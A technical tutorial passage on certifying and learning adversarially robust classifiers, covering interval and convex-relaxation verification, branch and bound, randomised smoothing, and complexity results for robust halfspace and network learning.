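In the Euclidean norm, each layer of f can stretch a vector by a factor of up to √2, so the product is K = 2. At x = 0 the output is 1, which is 1.5 above the threshold, so the certified radius is 1.5/2 = 0.75, too small to cover [−1, 1]. The product combines the worst cases of the two layers, which cannot occur together. The output layer stretches by √2 only if its two inputs move by equal amounts in opposite directions, and the two neurons never move in opposite directions when x changes.

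Interval bound propagation instead computes a box of possible values for each layer from the box before it. It multiplies the old centre by the weights to get the new centre, and the old half-widths by the absolute weights to get the new half-widths. It then applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval. For the network f, relu(x + 1) lies in [0, 2] and relu(x) in [0, 1], so the method bounds their difference by [−1, 2]. Since −1 is below the threshold of −0.5, the method fails to certify f, even though f is robust. The bound is loose because an output of −1 would need x to be −1 in one neuron and 1 in the other.

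The errors that accumulate from layer to layer can grow exponentially with depth. For example, eight layers can each rotate a pair of numbers by 45°, with thresholds that keep every neuron on. Together they make a full turn and return the input unchanged, apart from a constant that the last layer can remove. But each rotation widens the intervals by a factor of √2, so the final intervals are 16 times too wide. The product of Lipschitz constants is exact in this example, because a rotation doesn't stretch Euclidean lengths.

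The product rarely works this well for real networks. Weng and colleagues found that it certifies radii close to zero for deep networks. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and with two hidden layers it is NP-hard to approximate, as Froese and colleagues show. Even the exact constant may certify too small a radius. For f, the constant is 1, which certifies a radius of 1.5 at x = 0, but the true radius is infinite.

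### The triangle around one ReLU

We can keep part of the lost dependence by bounding each neuron with linear functions of its input. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron outputs z, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. The uncertain case is l < 0 < u. The output h then satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the plane of z and h, these inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u, so it is the function's tightest convex relaxation on that interval. Replacing every uncertain neuron with its triangle turns verification into a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time.

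The triangle gives the right answer for f. The neuron relu(x + 1) is always on, so it outputs x + 1. The other neuron outputs at most (x + 1)/2, so f is at least (x + 1)/2, which is never negative on [−1, 1]. The interval method misses this because it bounds the two neurons separately, even though both take the same x as input.

If we change x + 1 to x + ½, the triangle is no longer exact. At x = −½, relu(x + ½) may be 0 while the triangle allows the other neuron to output ¼, although relu(−½) is 0. These are the ranges for x in [−1, 1]:

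| Network | True range | Intervals | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| relu(x + 1) − relu(x) | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | [0, 1] |
| relu(x + ½) − relu(x) | [0, 0.5] | [−1, 1.5] | [−0.25, 0.75] |

Many fast verifiers simplify the triangle further. Weng and colleagues bound the ReLU between two parallel lines, which lets them carry linear bounds through the layers without solving a linear program. On small networks, the exact radii were two to three times their certified radii, and their method ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact solver of Katz and colleagues.

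In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that any method that relaxes each neuron separately, as a function of its weighted sum, gives a bound no better than that of the full linear program with triangles. Methods that work with the dual optimisation problem have the same limit.

They then measured the limit, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives bounds on robust error on MNIST for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact solver had a one-hour limit, and only a range is available where it ran out of time on some images.

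| Training | Max-norm reach | Exact solver | Best triangle bound | Fast relaxed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To minimise a relaxed bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the adversarially trained network, even the best triangle bound is at least 27 points above the true robust error. Solving the linear program exactly, rather than approximating it as faster methods do, removes only a small part of the gap. Certified radii show a similar gap. For networks with standard or adversarial training on MNIST, attacks first succeeded at distances 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius, though part of this difference may be due to attacks missing the nearest adversarial example.

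The bottom row of the table is more encouraging. Training a network to reduce a relaxed bound can produce one that relaxations analyse well, and the gap shrinks to less than 3 points.

### Relaxing several neurons together

The triangle is the best convex relaxation of a ReLU as a function of its weighted sum, but it doesn't use the separate values of the inputs. Take relu(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1. At (1, −1) the sum is 0, and the triangle allows an output of up to 1. But the true output never exceeds 1 + x₂, which is 0 at that point. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) adds inequalities of this kind, which still concern one neuron at a time, and exceeds the limit that Salman and colleagues found.

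Other methods relate several neurons to one another. In relu(x + ½) − relu(x), the first neuron's output is never smaller than the second's. Adding this inequality to the linear program raises the lower bound from −0.25 to 0, the exact value. *Beyond the single neuron convex barrier for neural network certification* (Gagandeep Singh and colleagues, 2019) proposed relaxing groups of neurons jointly. Joint relaxation restores some of the dependence between neurons that separate triangles lose, but the number of possible groups and the computation needed to describe each one grow quickly.

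Joint relaxation is also limited if it handles one layer at a time. Let the first layer compute h₁ = relu(x) and h₂ = relu(−x), and let the rest of the network compute h₁ − relu(h₁ − h₂). At least one of h₁ and h₂ is always 0, so the network outputs 0 for every x. Over the input range [−1, 1], the first layer outputs (h₁, h₂) = (1, 0) at x = 1 and (0, 1) at x = −1. Any convex set containing both points also contains their midpoint, (½, ½), where the rest of the network outputs ½. We therefore cannot prove that the output stays below ½ from any convex description of the first layer, however many neurons it treats together. Including x in the description does not help, because the midpoint then has x = 0 and the same h₁ and h₂.

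A relaxation that covered both layers at once would solve this example, but *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* points out that finding the tightest relaxation for a whole network is no easier than verifying the network.

Another option is to rewrite the network, because a much simpler network also outputs 0 everywhere. This raises the question of expressivity, or which functions have at least one network that a given convex relaxation can analyse exactly. Froese and colleagues cite work on this question by Baader and colleagues in 2024 and Mao and colleagues in 2026. A good answer would help more with training, where we can choose the network, than with verifying a network that somebody else has already trained.

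### Branch and bound

To get an exact answer, a verifier can split the problem into cases. Branch and bound works as follows:

1. Compute a relaxed bound on the score over the whole perturbation set. If the bound proves that the label cannot change, stop.
2. Otherwise, look for an actual attack. If one turns up, the network is not robust at this input.
3. If neither happens, choose an uncertain neuron and make two cases, one where it is on and one where it is off. The neuron is linear in each case, so the relaxation gets tighter.
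4. Repeat for both cases until every case has a proof or one of them contains an attack.

Splitting the second neuron once is enough to show that relu(x + ½) − relu(x) is never negative. When x is at least 0, both neurons are on and the output is ½. When x is at most 0, the second neuron outputs 0, so the output can't be negative. Splitting at x = 0 also makes the analysis exact for the two-layer example, which no convex description of the first layer could do.

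In the worst case, the search has to consider every combination, which means 2^N cases for N neurons. Katz and colleagues' solver proved several properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, so the worst case is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, cases. The solver succeeded because it did not have to split most neurons into separate cases, but a single query could still take hours.

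Each run checks only whether the network is robust at one radius. A standard way to find the robust radius is binary search over repeated runs, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes. Ten runs narrow it to about a thousandth of the starting range. The paper's method speeds up the search by skipping combinations of cases that earlier runs ruled out at larger radii, since a combination that contains no attack in a large ball contains none in a smaller ball inside it.

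Modern verifiers compute most of their bounds on graphics processors. The winner of the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds like those of Weng and colleagues, but adjusts the slopes of its lower lines by gradient ascent. It also adds the on/off constraints from branching to those bounds and uses cutting planes, extra inequalities that exclude impossible combinations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or valid attack and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

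The competition also had to account for rounding. A proof usually treats a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer runs it with limited precision. In earlier years, an attack could count even if it slightly exceeded the input limits, so one tool could prove a network robust while another produced an accepted attack on it. The 2026 rules required attacks to stay exactly within the input limits. An attack that succeeded only with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output earned points but did not count against a tool that had proved robustness. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the reference computation also rounds.

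*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks with more than a few million neurons are still hard to verify.

### How much accuracy can be certified

A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. Networks trained for verification achieve the highest certified accuracy. Although interval bounds are loose, training methods based on them currently do better than those based on tighter relaxations.

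In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared such methods on CIFAR-10. They tuned each method automatically and verified the resulting networks with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. IBP trains on the loss computed from interval bounds. SABR propagates a smaller box around a point that an attack found. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss under attack. The table gives one of the reported settings for each method.

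| Max change per pixel | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.18% | 35.27% |

At a radius of 2/255, less than 1% of a pixel's range, about 64% of test images have a proof of robustness. At 8/255, about 35% do, and the plain interval method performs as well as later methods. That method reached 34.97% in 2021, so certified accuracy at this radius has barely improved in five years.

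Even these figures are somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's custom of tuning on the test images. When they tuned on separate images, every method's results got worse.

Longer verification would probably not help much. Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the best trade-offs on CIFAR-10 unchanged, while the total time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208. The low figures at 8/255 seem to be due mostly to the limits of the training methods.

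### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing certifies a new classifier built from the network, rather than the network itself. This smoothed classifier returns the label that the network gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each coordinate of x. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed the standard version in 2019, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

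With two labels, suppose the network gives the more common one with probability p. The smoothed label then cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58.

To see why, suppose the noisy inputs that receive the common label form a region with probability p, and the adversary then moves x by a distance r. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the region of probability p that loses the most probability under this move is a halfspace whose boundary is perpendicular to the move. Its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), so every other region of probability p keeps at least that much. This lower bound stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

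If the network is itself a halfspace and x lies at distance D from the boundary, then p = Φ(D/σ), so the formula returns exactly D. Smoothing also leaves the halfspace unchanged. For a general network, the formula depends on the network only through p, so the number of layers and neurons does not matter. However, the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, and the original network may still have an adversarial example very close to x.

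We also have to estimate p by running the network on many noisy copies of x, so the certificate holds only with high probability. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% sure that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of about 3.2σ. The largest radius we can certify grows slowly with more samples. More noise also increases it, but makes the images harder to classify.

Dimension matters again for max-norm attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. With σ = 0.25, certifying that distance would require a p so close to 1 that confirming it at the same confidence would take trillions of samples. For changes of 2/255, a p of about 0.96 is enough.

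## Do efficient algorithms for robust halfspaces extend beyond one halfspace?

Polynomial-time algorithms can find a robust single halfspace when the labels are clean or when some have been flipped at random. Fitting a neural network is NP-hard in the worst case even without requiring robustness, and the strongest positive results assume Gaussian inputs.

### Clean labels

Suppose some halfspace has no robust errors on the training set. If the adversary has reach ρ, finding such a halfspace means finding w and b with

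yᵢ(w·xᵢ − b) > ρ‖w‖\* for every example i.

If two halfspaces meet these conditions, so does the halfspace whose weights are the average of theirs, because the left side of each condition becomes the average of the two original left sides, and the norm is at most the average of the two original norms. The solutions therefore form a convex set, and finding a point in such a set is a standard problem. For a max-norm adversary, this problem is a linear program.

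*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) extends this to much more general perturbation sets with the ellipsoid method. The method keeps an ellipsoid that contains solutions and tests the halfspace at its centre. If the adversary can make that halfspace err on example i by moving it to z, then every robust halfspace (w′, b′) satisfies yᵢ(w′·z − b′) > 0, and the tested one does not. This inequality is linear in the weights, so it rules out at least half of the ellipsoid. The search continues in a smaller ellipsoid that encloses the rest. If the numbers have β bits, on the order of d²β rounds suffice.

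To handle the adversary, the method needs only a procedure that finds a perturbation that makes the classifier err or shows that none exists. If this certification is efficient for halfspaces, then robust fitting is too, and so is robust learning in the realizable setting.

### Randomly flipped labels

Now suppose that random noise flips each label independently with probability η < 1/2. A single flipped label can make it impossible for any halfspace to fit the training set, so the feasibility approach fails. The usual remedy is to minimise a convex loss such as the hinge loss max{0, 1 − s/γ}, where s is the margin on an example and γ is the adversary's reach. But the loss on a flipped example grows with its distance from the boundary and is 11 at a distance of 10γ, so minimising it favours halfspaces that keep flipped examples close to the boundary.

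Montasser and colleagues use a loss with two slopes instead:

φ(s) = (1 − λ)(1 − s/γ) for s ≤ γ, and λ(1 − s/γ) for s > γ.

The parameter λ is slightly larger than η. If we simplify by setting λ = η and let z be the margin under the clean label, the expected loss is (1 − η)φ(z) + ηφ(−z), and changes in the two terms cancel once z exceeds γ. With η = 0.1, it is 1.62 at z = −γ, 0.9 at z = 0, and 0.18 for all z ≥ γ. The expected hinge loss would rise from 0.2 at z = γ to 1.1 at z = 10γ.

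Stochastic mirror descent, a form of gradient descent that suits general norms, minimises this loss. Suppose a share η of the labels is flipped at random, and some halfspace had no robust errors at reach γ before the flips. The method then finds a halfspace whose robust error is at most η + ε at reach (1 − c)γ, for any fixed c > 0. No classifier can get an error below η on such labels. The running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε, 1/γ and 1/(1 − 2η), and the result holds for every p-norm.

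### Arbitrary noise

In the agnostic setting the wrong labels can follow any pattern, and even ordinary fitting of halfspaces is NP-hard. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, show that a max-norm adversary does not make the problem easier. Let the inputs lie in [−1, 1]^d, let the adversary's reach be ½, and scale the weights so that their absolute values sum to 1. Then:

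1. Append the label y to each input x as an extra coordinate. Let v be the weight on this coordinate and u the list of the other weights. Because y² = 1, the margin on the new example is y(u·x) + v.
2. Add many copies of a positive example with 1 in every original coordinate and 0 in the new one. A halfspace is robust on these copies only if the weights in u sum to at least ½, which leaves at most ½ for v.
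3. Such a halfspace is robust on an altered example only if y(u·x) ≥ 0, which means that u labels the original example correctly.

In the other direction, we can turn an accurate halfspace with non-negative weights into a robust one by scaling its weights to sum to ½ and setting v = ½. The known hard instances have accurate halfspaces of this kind, so no polynomial-time proper learner can get within any constant factor of the lowest robust error unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm.

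The reduction fails if the learner's halfspace has to withstand only a slightly smaller reach, because v can then exceed ½ and hide mistakes in u. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore allow the learner's robust error at reach (1 − ν)γ to be up to 1 + δ times the lowest robust error at reach γ. Their algorithm relies on an online learner, which sees examples one at a time. If some halfspace fits all the examples with margin γ, the online learner makes at most M mistakes, where a mistake is a failure to classify an example correctly with margin (1 − ν)γ.

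1. Start with an empty list and run the online learner on it to get a halfspace.
2. Find the training examples on which this halfspace makes robust errors. If there are none, stop. Otherwise, stop with probability one half.
3. Add one of these examples to the list at random, and repeat up to M + 1 times.

If the current halfspace has more than 1 + δ times as many errors as the best one, then at least a fraction δ/(1 + δ) of its errors are on examples that the best halfspace gets right. A run is lucky if it adds only such examples and never stops at a bad halfspace. Such a run makes at most M mistakes, so it ends with a good halfspace. This happens with probability at least (δ/4)^(M+1), so the learner repeats the procedure many times and keeps the best result.

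For a Euclidean adversary and inputs of length at most 1, M is of order 1/(ν²γ²), regardless of the dimension. For fixed ν and δ, the running time is 2^O(1/γ²) times a polynomial in d/ε. For a max-norm adversary, M also contains a factor of log d, and the running time becomes d^O(1/γ²) times a polynomial in 1/ε. Both running times are polynomial in d for fixed γ but impractical for small γ. With M = 25 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the number of runs is about 4 × 10⁴¹.

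### Lower bounds that lost their premise

Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi had already studied the Euclidean case in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019). They proved that no proper learner can get within a constant factor of the best halfspace in time much below 2^(1/γ²), assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. For the max norm, the 2020 paper showed that the exponent 1/γ² on d is necessary up to a constant factor when ν is small. That proof relies on the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger assumption that it takes exponential time even to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates a fixed fraction of the clauses.

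OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 removed the premise of both lower bounds. The gap version is also false, because an algorithm that solves 3-SAT can tell the two kinds of formula apart. The refutation does not produce a faster learner, since the reductions turn a fast learner into a fast 3-SAT algorithm, not the reverse. But there is no longer a proof that max-norm attacks are harder to learn against than Euclidean ones.

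The Euclidean bound may be recoverable under a weaker hypothesis. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, the new algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time of roughly exp(n/√log n). For large n this is still slower than 2^(n^0.99), so the algorithm does not contradict the hypothesis that 3-SAT takes time 2^(n^(1−o(1))) on formulas of length n. The 2019 reduction turns such a formula into a learning problem with γ of about 1/√n, up to factors smaller than any power of n. Under the weaker hypothesis, it therefore still gives a lower bound of 2^((1/γ)^(2−o(1))). The same argument does not recover the max-norm bound, which fixes the exponent up to a constant.

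Other results in the 2019 paper rest on different assumptions. A proper learner that matches the best halfspace's error with no extra factor, in time f(1/γ) times a polynomial in d and 1/ε, can exist only if there is a comparably fast algorithm for finding k mutually connected vertices in a graph. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that no such algorithm exists, but the hypothesis's failure does not provide one. Diakonikolas and colleagues also show that if NP ≠ RP and the Sliding Scale Conjecture holds, no polynomial-time proper learner can get within a factor of (1/γ)^c of the best halfspace's error, for some constant c > 0. That conjecture concerns how reliably one can check a proof by reading a few of its symbols.

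All these lower bounds are for proper learners. Improper learners for the Euclidean case run in time 2^Õ(1/γ), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. However, they need a number of examples exponential in 1/γ and guarantee only ordinary accuracy.

### Quadratic classifiers and small networks

Montasser and colleagues point out that the ellipsoid method also works for halfspaces over fixed features of the input, provided we can find the perturbations that cause misclassification. This covers a sign network in which we train only the output neuron. The features are the first-layer outputs, and the adversary chooses among the reachable patterns R(x). Robustly fitting the output neuron is feasible when the network has few inputs, because there are few patterns to check, but the list can be exponentially long when it has many.

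A quadratic threshold function labels x by the sign of a degree-2 polynomial, so it is a halfspace over the products xᵢxⱼ and the original inputs. Without an adversary or noise, a linear program can fit it. With a max-norm adversary, it is hard even to check whether the adversary can change the label at a given point. Suppose each vertex of a graph has an input zᵢ between −1 and 1, and add up (zᵢ − zⱼ)²/4 over all the edges. This sum reaches its maximum at a point where every zᵢ is −1 or 1, and there it counts the edges between the vertices at 1 and those at −1. An adversary that starts at the origin and can change each input by up to 1 can therefore raise the sum to at least k exactly when the graph has a cut of at least k edges, and deciding whether such a cut exists is NP-complete.

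Pranjal Awasthi, Abhratanu Dutta and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan proved in 2019 that learning is hard here as well. Unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time proper learner can robustly learn quadratic threshold functions against max-norm attacks, even weakly, and even when a perfect one exists. The shape of the perturbation set matters a great deal. Over a Euclidean ball, we can find the worst move against a quadratic in polynomial time to any precision, so the ellipsoid method applies again. (This consequence is not in the papers.)

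Fitting these classifiers is also hard without the robustness requirement when the noise is arbitrary. Assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, Ilias Diakonikolas, Ryan O'Donnell, Rocco Servedio and Yi Wu showed in 2011 that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a threshold function of a given degree that does noticeably better than chance on the data, even if another of the same degree fits almost all of it. The conjecture says that certain constraint problems are NP-hard even to solve approximately. OpenAI released a proof in October 2026, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*, so the 2011 theorem is now an NP-hardness result.

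For networks, the set of robust solutions is no longer convex. Suppose the data on the line are a positive example at 0 and negatives at −3 and 3, and the adversary can move each point by up to 0.5. A network with hidden neurons sign(x + 1) and sign(1 − x) and an AND gate at the output has no robust errors. Swapping the two hidden neurons changes the weights but not the classifier. Averaging the two weight settings gives both neurons an input weight of 0, so the resulting network outputs +1 everywhere and misclassifies both negatives.

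Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a sign network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron can fit a training set. Robust fitting is at least as hard, because scaling up the inputs turns any fit to a finite training set into a robust one. The argument that a norm-ball adversary never lowers the VC dimension uses the same scaling.

An improper learner avoids this obstacle, but learning an intersection of two halfspaces is still difficult because a negative label does not show which halfspace the example falls outside. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gives the first algorithm for this problem that takes less than exponential time in the number of inputs n for any distribution of examples. The algorithm picks a random direction and keeps the examples that lie far along it. With probability of about 2^(−√n),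 ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, one of the hidden halfspaces gives almost all the kept examples the same label, which leaves at most one halfspace to learn. For any Boolean function of k halfspaces, the method takes time 2^(√n·(log n)^O(k)). It assumes clean labels and guarantees only ordinary accuracy, not robust accuracy.

### Boundary volume

Much more is possible if the inputs follow a known distribution. The *boundary volume* of a classifier f at radius r is

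P[ f changes its label somewhere within Euclidean distance r of x ].

The boundary volume is the probability that an input lands in the margin area, where the corrupted classifier outputs ⊥. A learner that keeps both the boundary volume and the ordinary error small therefore has a small robust error. For a halfspace and standard Gaussian inputs, the boundary volume is at most the probability that an input lands in a strip of width 2r, which is about 0.8r.

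The standard agnostic learner for halfspaces under this distribution fits a polynomial p of degree Õ(1/ε²) to the labels by minimising the average of |p(x) − y|, then outputs +1 wherever p exceeds a threshold. It uses d^Õ(1/ε²) time and samples, and its ordinary error is within ε of the best halfspace's. However, its output is a thresholded polynomial rather than a halfspace, and very small perturbations can change the labels of many points. For example, the sign of the product x₁x₂⋯x₁₀₀ flips when one coordinate changes sign, and about 55% of Gaussian points have some coordinate within r = 0.01 of zero. For a halfspace, at most 0.8% of points are that close to the boundary.

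*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) fixes this in three stages. The method works for Gaussian inputs and for a wider family of distributions with similarly light tails.

1. They fit the polynomial under two extra convex constraints. Random noise around a typical point must seldom change the output, and very few points may be *isolated*, meaning that noise around them usually changes the output.
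2. They convert the polynomial into a classifier. A random threshold meets each requirement on average, but perhaps no single threshold meets all of them at once. They show that a weighted mixture of four thresholds does, cut the space into four slabs along a random direction, and use one threshold in each.
3. A local corrector estimates how often noise around x changes the label, and flips the label at x if that happens too often.

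Suppose that noise around x changes the label less than 10% of the time, and that the noise is several times larger than r. Then any point within r of x has nearly the same noisy neighbours as x. If that point has the other label, its label differs from most of its neighbours' labels, so the corrector flips it to match x. This makes the corrected classifier robust at x. The correction is randomised smoothing again, applied to a function that the first two stages have made suitable for it.

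The final classifier's ordinary error is within O(ε) of the best halfspace, and its boundary volume is O(r + ε). The running time is still d^Õ(1/ε²), so robustness adds almost nothing to it. This running time matches a lower bound for *statistical query* algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages. Most known learning methods, including polynomial regression, have this form. The lower bound does not depend on any unproved hypothesis, so the 2026 results do not affect it. The algorithm is only theoretical, because a polynomial of degree 100 in 784 variables has about 10¹³⁴ coefficients.

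### A band that the correction erases

A halfspace has no isolated points, because noise carries a point across a single hyperplane less than half the time. Two halfspaces can produce isolated points. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, consider a classifier that outputs +1 only in a band of width r/100 between two parallel hyperplanes. If the noise has standard deviation r, a noisy copy of any point lands in the band at most 0.4% of the time. Every point in the band is therefore isolated, and the corrector turns the classifier into the constant −1.

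Erasing the band can reduce ordinary accuracy. It does not lower the number of points that are safe from attack, because an adversary with reach r could already flip every point in the band. But if the band passes through the origin, the ordinary error can rise by about 0.004r. With r = 0.1, the increase is 0.0004, which is too much if the learner must get within 0.00001 of the best classifier. If r is no larger than ε, the increase would fit within the error allowance.

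### One extra variable

Lange and colleagues instead build robustness into the polynomial. One could try to limit how much the polynomial varies over the ball around a typical point, but finding the maximum of a polynomial over a ball is NP-hard. They therefore learn a polynomial Q(x, a) with one more variable. Q(x, 0) is the prediction at x, Q(x, r) is meant to be an upper bound on the predictions within distance r, and Q(x, −r) a lower bound. The training data contain no distances to the boundary, so the bounds have to come from a consistency condition:

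‖∇ₓQ‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

In words, Q must rise at least as fast in a as it can in any direction of x. If y is within distance r of x, then along the straight line from (x, r) to (y, 0), the first coordinate moves by at most one unit for each unit that a falls. The fall in a therefore lowers Q by at least as much as the change in the first coordinate can raise it, so Q(y, 0) ≤ Q(x, r). The same argument from (x, −r) gives Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(y, 0).

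The condition is convex in the coefficients of Q, and so is a limit on the average gap between Q(x, r) and Q(x, −r). A convex program can therefore find the most accurate Q that satisfies both, without ever computing a worst perturbation. (The idea came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the paper.)

This method preserves the band. For a ≥ 0, let Q(x, a) be 1 if x is in the band or within distance a of it. For a < 0, let it be 1 only if x is at least |a| inside the band. Q(x, 0) is the original classifier. Q(x, r) and Q(x, −r) differ only in a strip of width 2.01r, which has probability about 0.8r. The method records the points in this strip as vulnerable without changing their labels.

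This Q jumps between 0 and 1, so it is not a polynomial. The proof smooths it with Gaussian noise and drops the high-degree terms, which introduces small violations of the consistency condition. The program therefore allows a tiny average violation, and a second smoothing step makes the bounds hold, with a small correction, around almost every point.

To get labels, the learner outputs +1 where the smoothed prediction is at least some threshold t. The label can change within distance r of x only if t lies between the lower and upper bounds at x. A random t between 0 and 1 lands between these bounds with probability at most the gap between the bounds, so if the average gap is small, the expected boundary volume is small too. As before, a constant number of thresholds, each for its own part of the space, meets both the accuracy and robustness requirements.

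### Running times for networks

The theorem applies to all classifiers whose boundary volume is at most Kr at every radius r. For Gaussian inputs, the learner's boundary volume is O(Kr) and its ordinary error is within ε of the best such classifier. The time is

d^Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴).

When Kr is at most of order ε, the first term dominates. The table gives the running time in that case and for any r, as well as the statistical query lower bound for ordinary agnostic learning.

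| Class | K | Time when Kr = O(ε) | Time for any r | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections of m halfspaces | √log m | d^Õ(log m/ε²) | d^Õ(log m/ε⁴) | d^Ω(log m/log log m + 1/ε²) |
| Boolean functions of m halfspaces | m | d^Õ(m²/ε²) | d^Õ(m²/ε⁴) | d^Ω(m²/ε²) |

When r is small, the robust learner for Boolean functions of m halfspaces is therefore as fast as any statistical query algorithm for the ordinary problem, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent of the running time.

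A sign network with one hidden layer of m neurons is a Boolean function of m halfspaces, so the second row covers it. Its decision boundary lies within the hyperplanes of its m hidden neurons, and each hyperplane contributes at most 0.8r to the boundary volume, so K ≤ 0.8m. Later layers only combine the first layer's signs, so the second row and this bound on K hold for sign networks of any depth with m first-layer neurons. If the only later layer is an AND gate, the network is an intersection of halfspaces and the first row applies. An OR gate gives a union, which has the same bounds.

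The running time depends heavily on the output weights. With 100 hidden neurons and ε = 0.1, the exponent on d is about 460 for an AND gate and a million for arbitrary output weights, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Both running times are polynomial in d for a fixed network size and accuracy, but they are too long for practical use.

The learner outputs a collection of thresholded polynomials rather than a sign network. A proper learner would output a member of its class, so the class's bound on K would apply to that output. Lange and colleagues report that Tikhonov and Vasilyan obtained proper agnostic learners for both classes in 2026, with similar exponents on d and additional overhead that depends only on m and ε.

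This guarantee is weaker than robust agnostic learning. Setting ε = Kr gives robust error of at most the lowest ordinary error in the class plus O(Kr), in time d^Õ(1/r²), but this bound need not be close to the lowest robust error. The guarantee is also for Euclidean perturbations, so covering changes of up to ρ in each of 784 inputs requires a radius of 28ρ.

The theorem also needs an assumption about the distribution. Without one, learning every classifier with small boundary volume can take exponentially many examples. If the data is spread over exponentially many points, all far from one another, then any labelling of them is robust, and knowing the labels of some points doesn't help predict the rest.

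One use of these algorithms is to replace a classifier from an untrusted source. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that lets a tiny change to the input control the output and that no efficient test can detect. A user could label fresh Gaussian inputs with the suspect classifier and train a replacement on them. The replacement has boundary volume O(Kr) whether or not the original was robust, and it approximately matches the original's predictions if some classifier with small K also does.

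The table does not cover ReLU networks. The boundary of a sign network lies in m hyperplanes, but the boundary of a ReLU network can have a separate flat piece for each on/off pattern of its neurons. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of N neurons can have on the order of N^d patterns, so counting hyperplanes gives no useful bound on K.

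## Does ordinary training find a robust network, as it does a robust linear classifier?

When the training data can be separated by a halfspace, ordinary gradient descent converges to the separating halfspace with the largest Euclidean robust radius, even without adversarial examples in training. Gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network also tends to maximise a margin, but one measured relative to the norm of the network's weights. On clustered data, this can produce a network that is far less robust than others of the same size.

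### The linear guarantee

A halfspace through the origin, with score w·x, can be trained with the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−s)), where s = y(w·x) is the margin. If w classifies every example correctly, doubling w lowers the loss, so no finite w is optimal. The weights therefore grow without limit during training, but the classifier depends only on their direction.

For large margins the loss is about e^(−s), so the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient. If two examples have margins of 5 and 10, the loss gives the first about 148 times as much weight as the second. Once w has doubled, the margins are 10 and 20 and the factor is about 22,000. In the limit, w is a weighted sum of the examples closest to the boundary, which is the optimality condition for this problem:

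minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

The Euclidean distance from xᵢ to the boundary is yᵢ(w·xᵢ)/‖w‖, so the solution makes the smallest of these distances as large as possible. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved this convergence in 2018. (If training also adjusts a threshold b, the limit minimises ‖w‖² + b², which can give a slightly different halfspace.)

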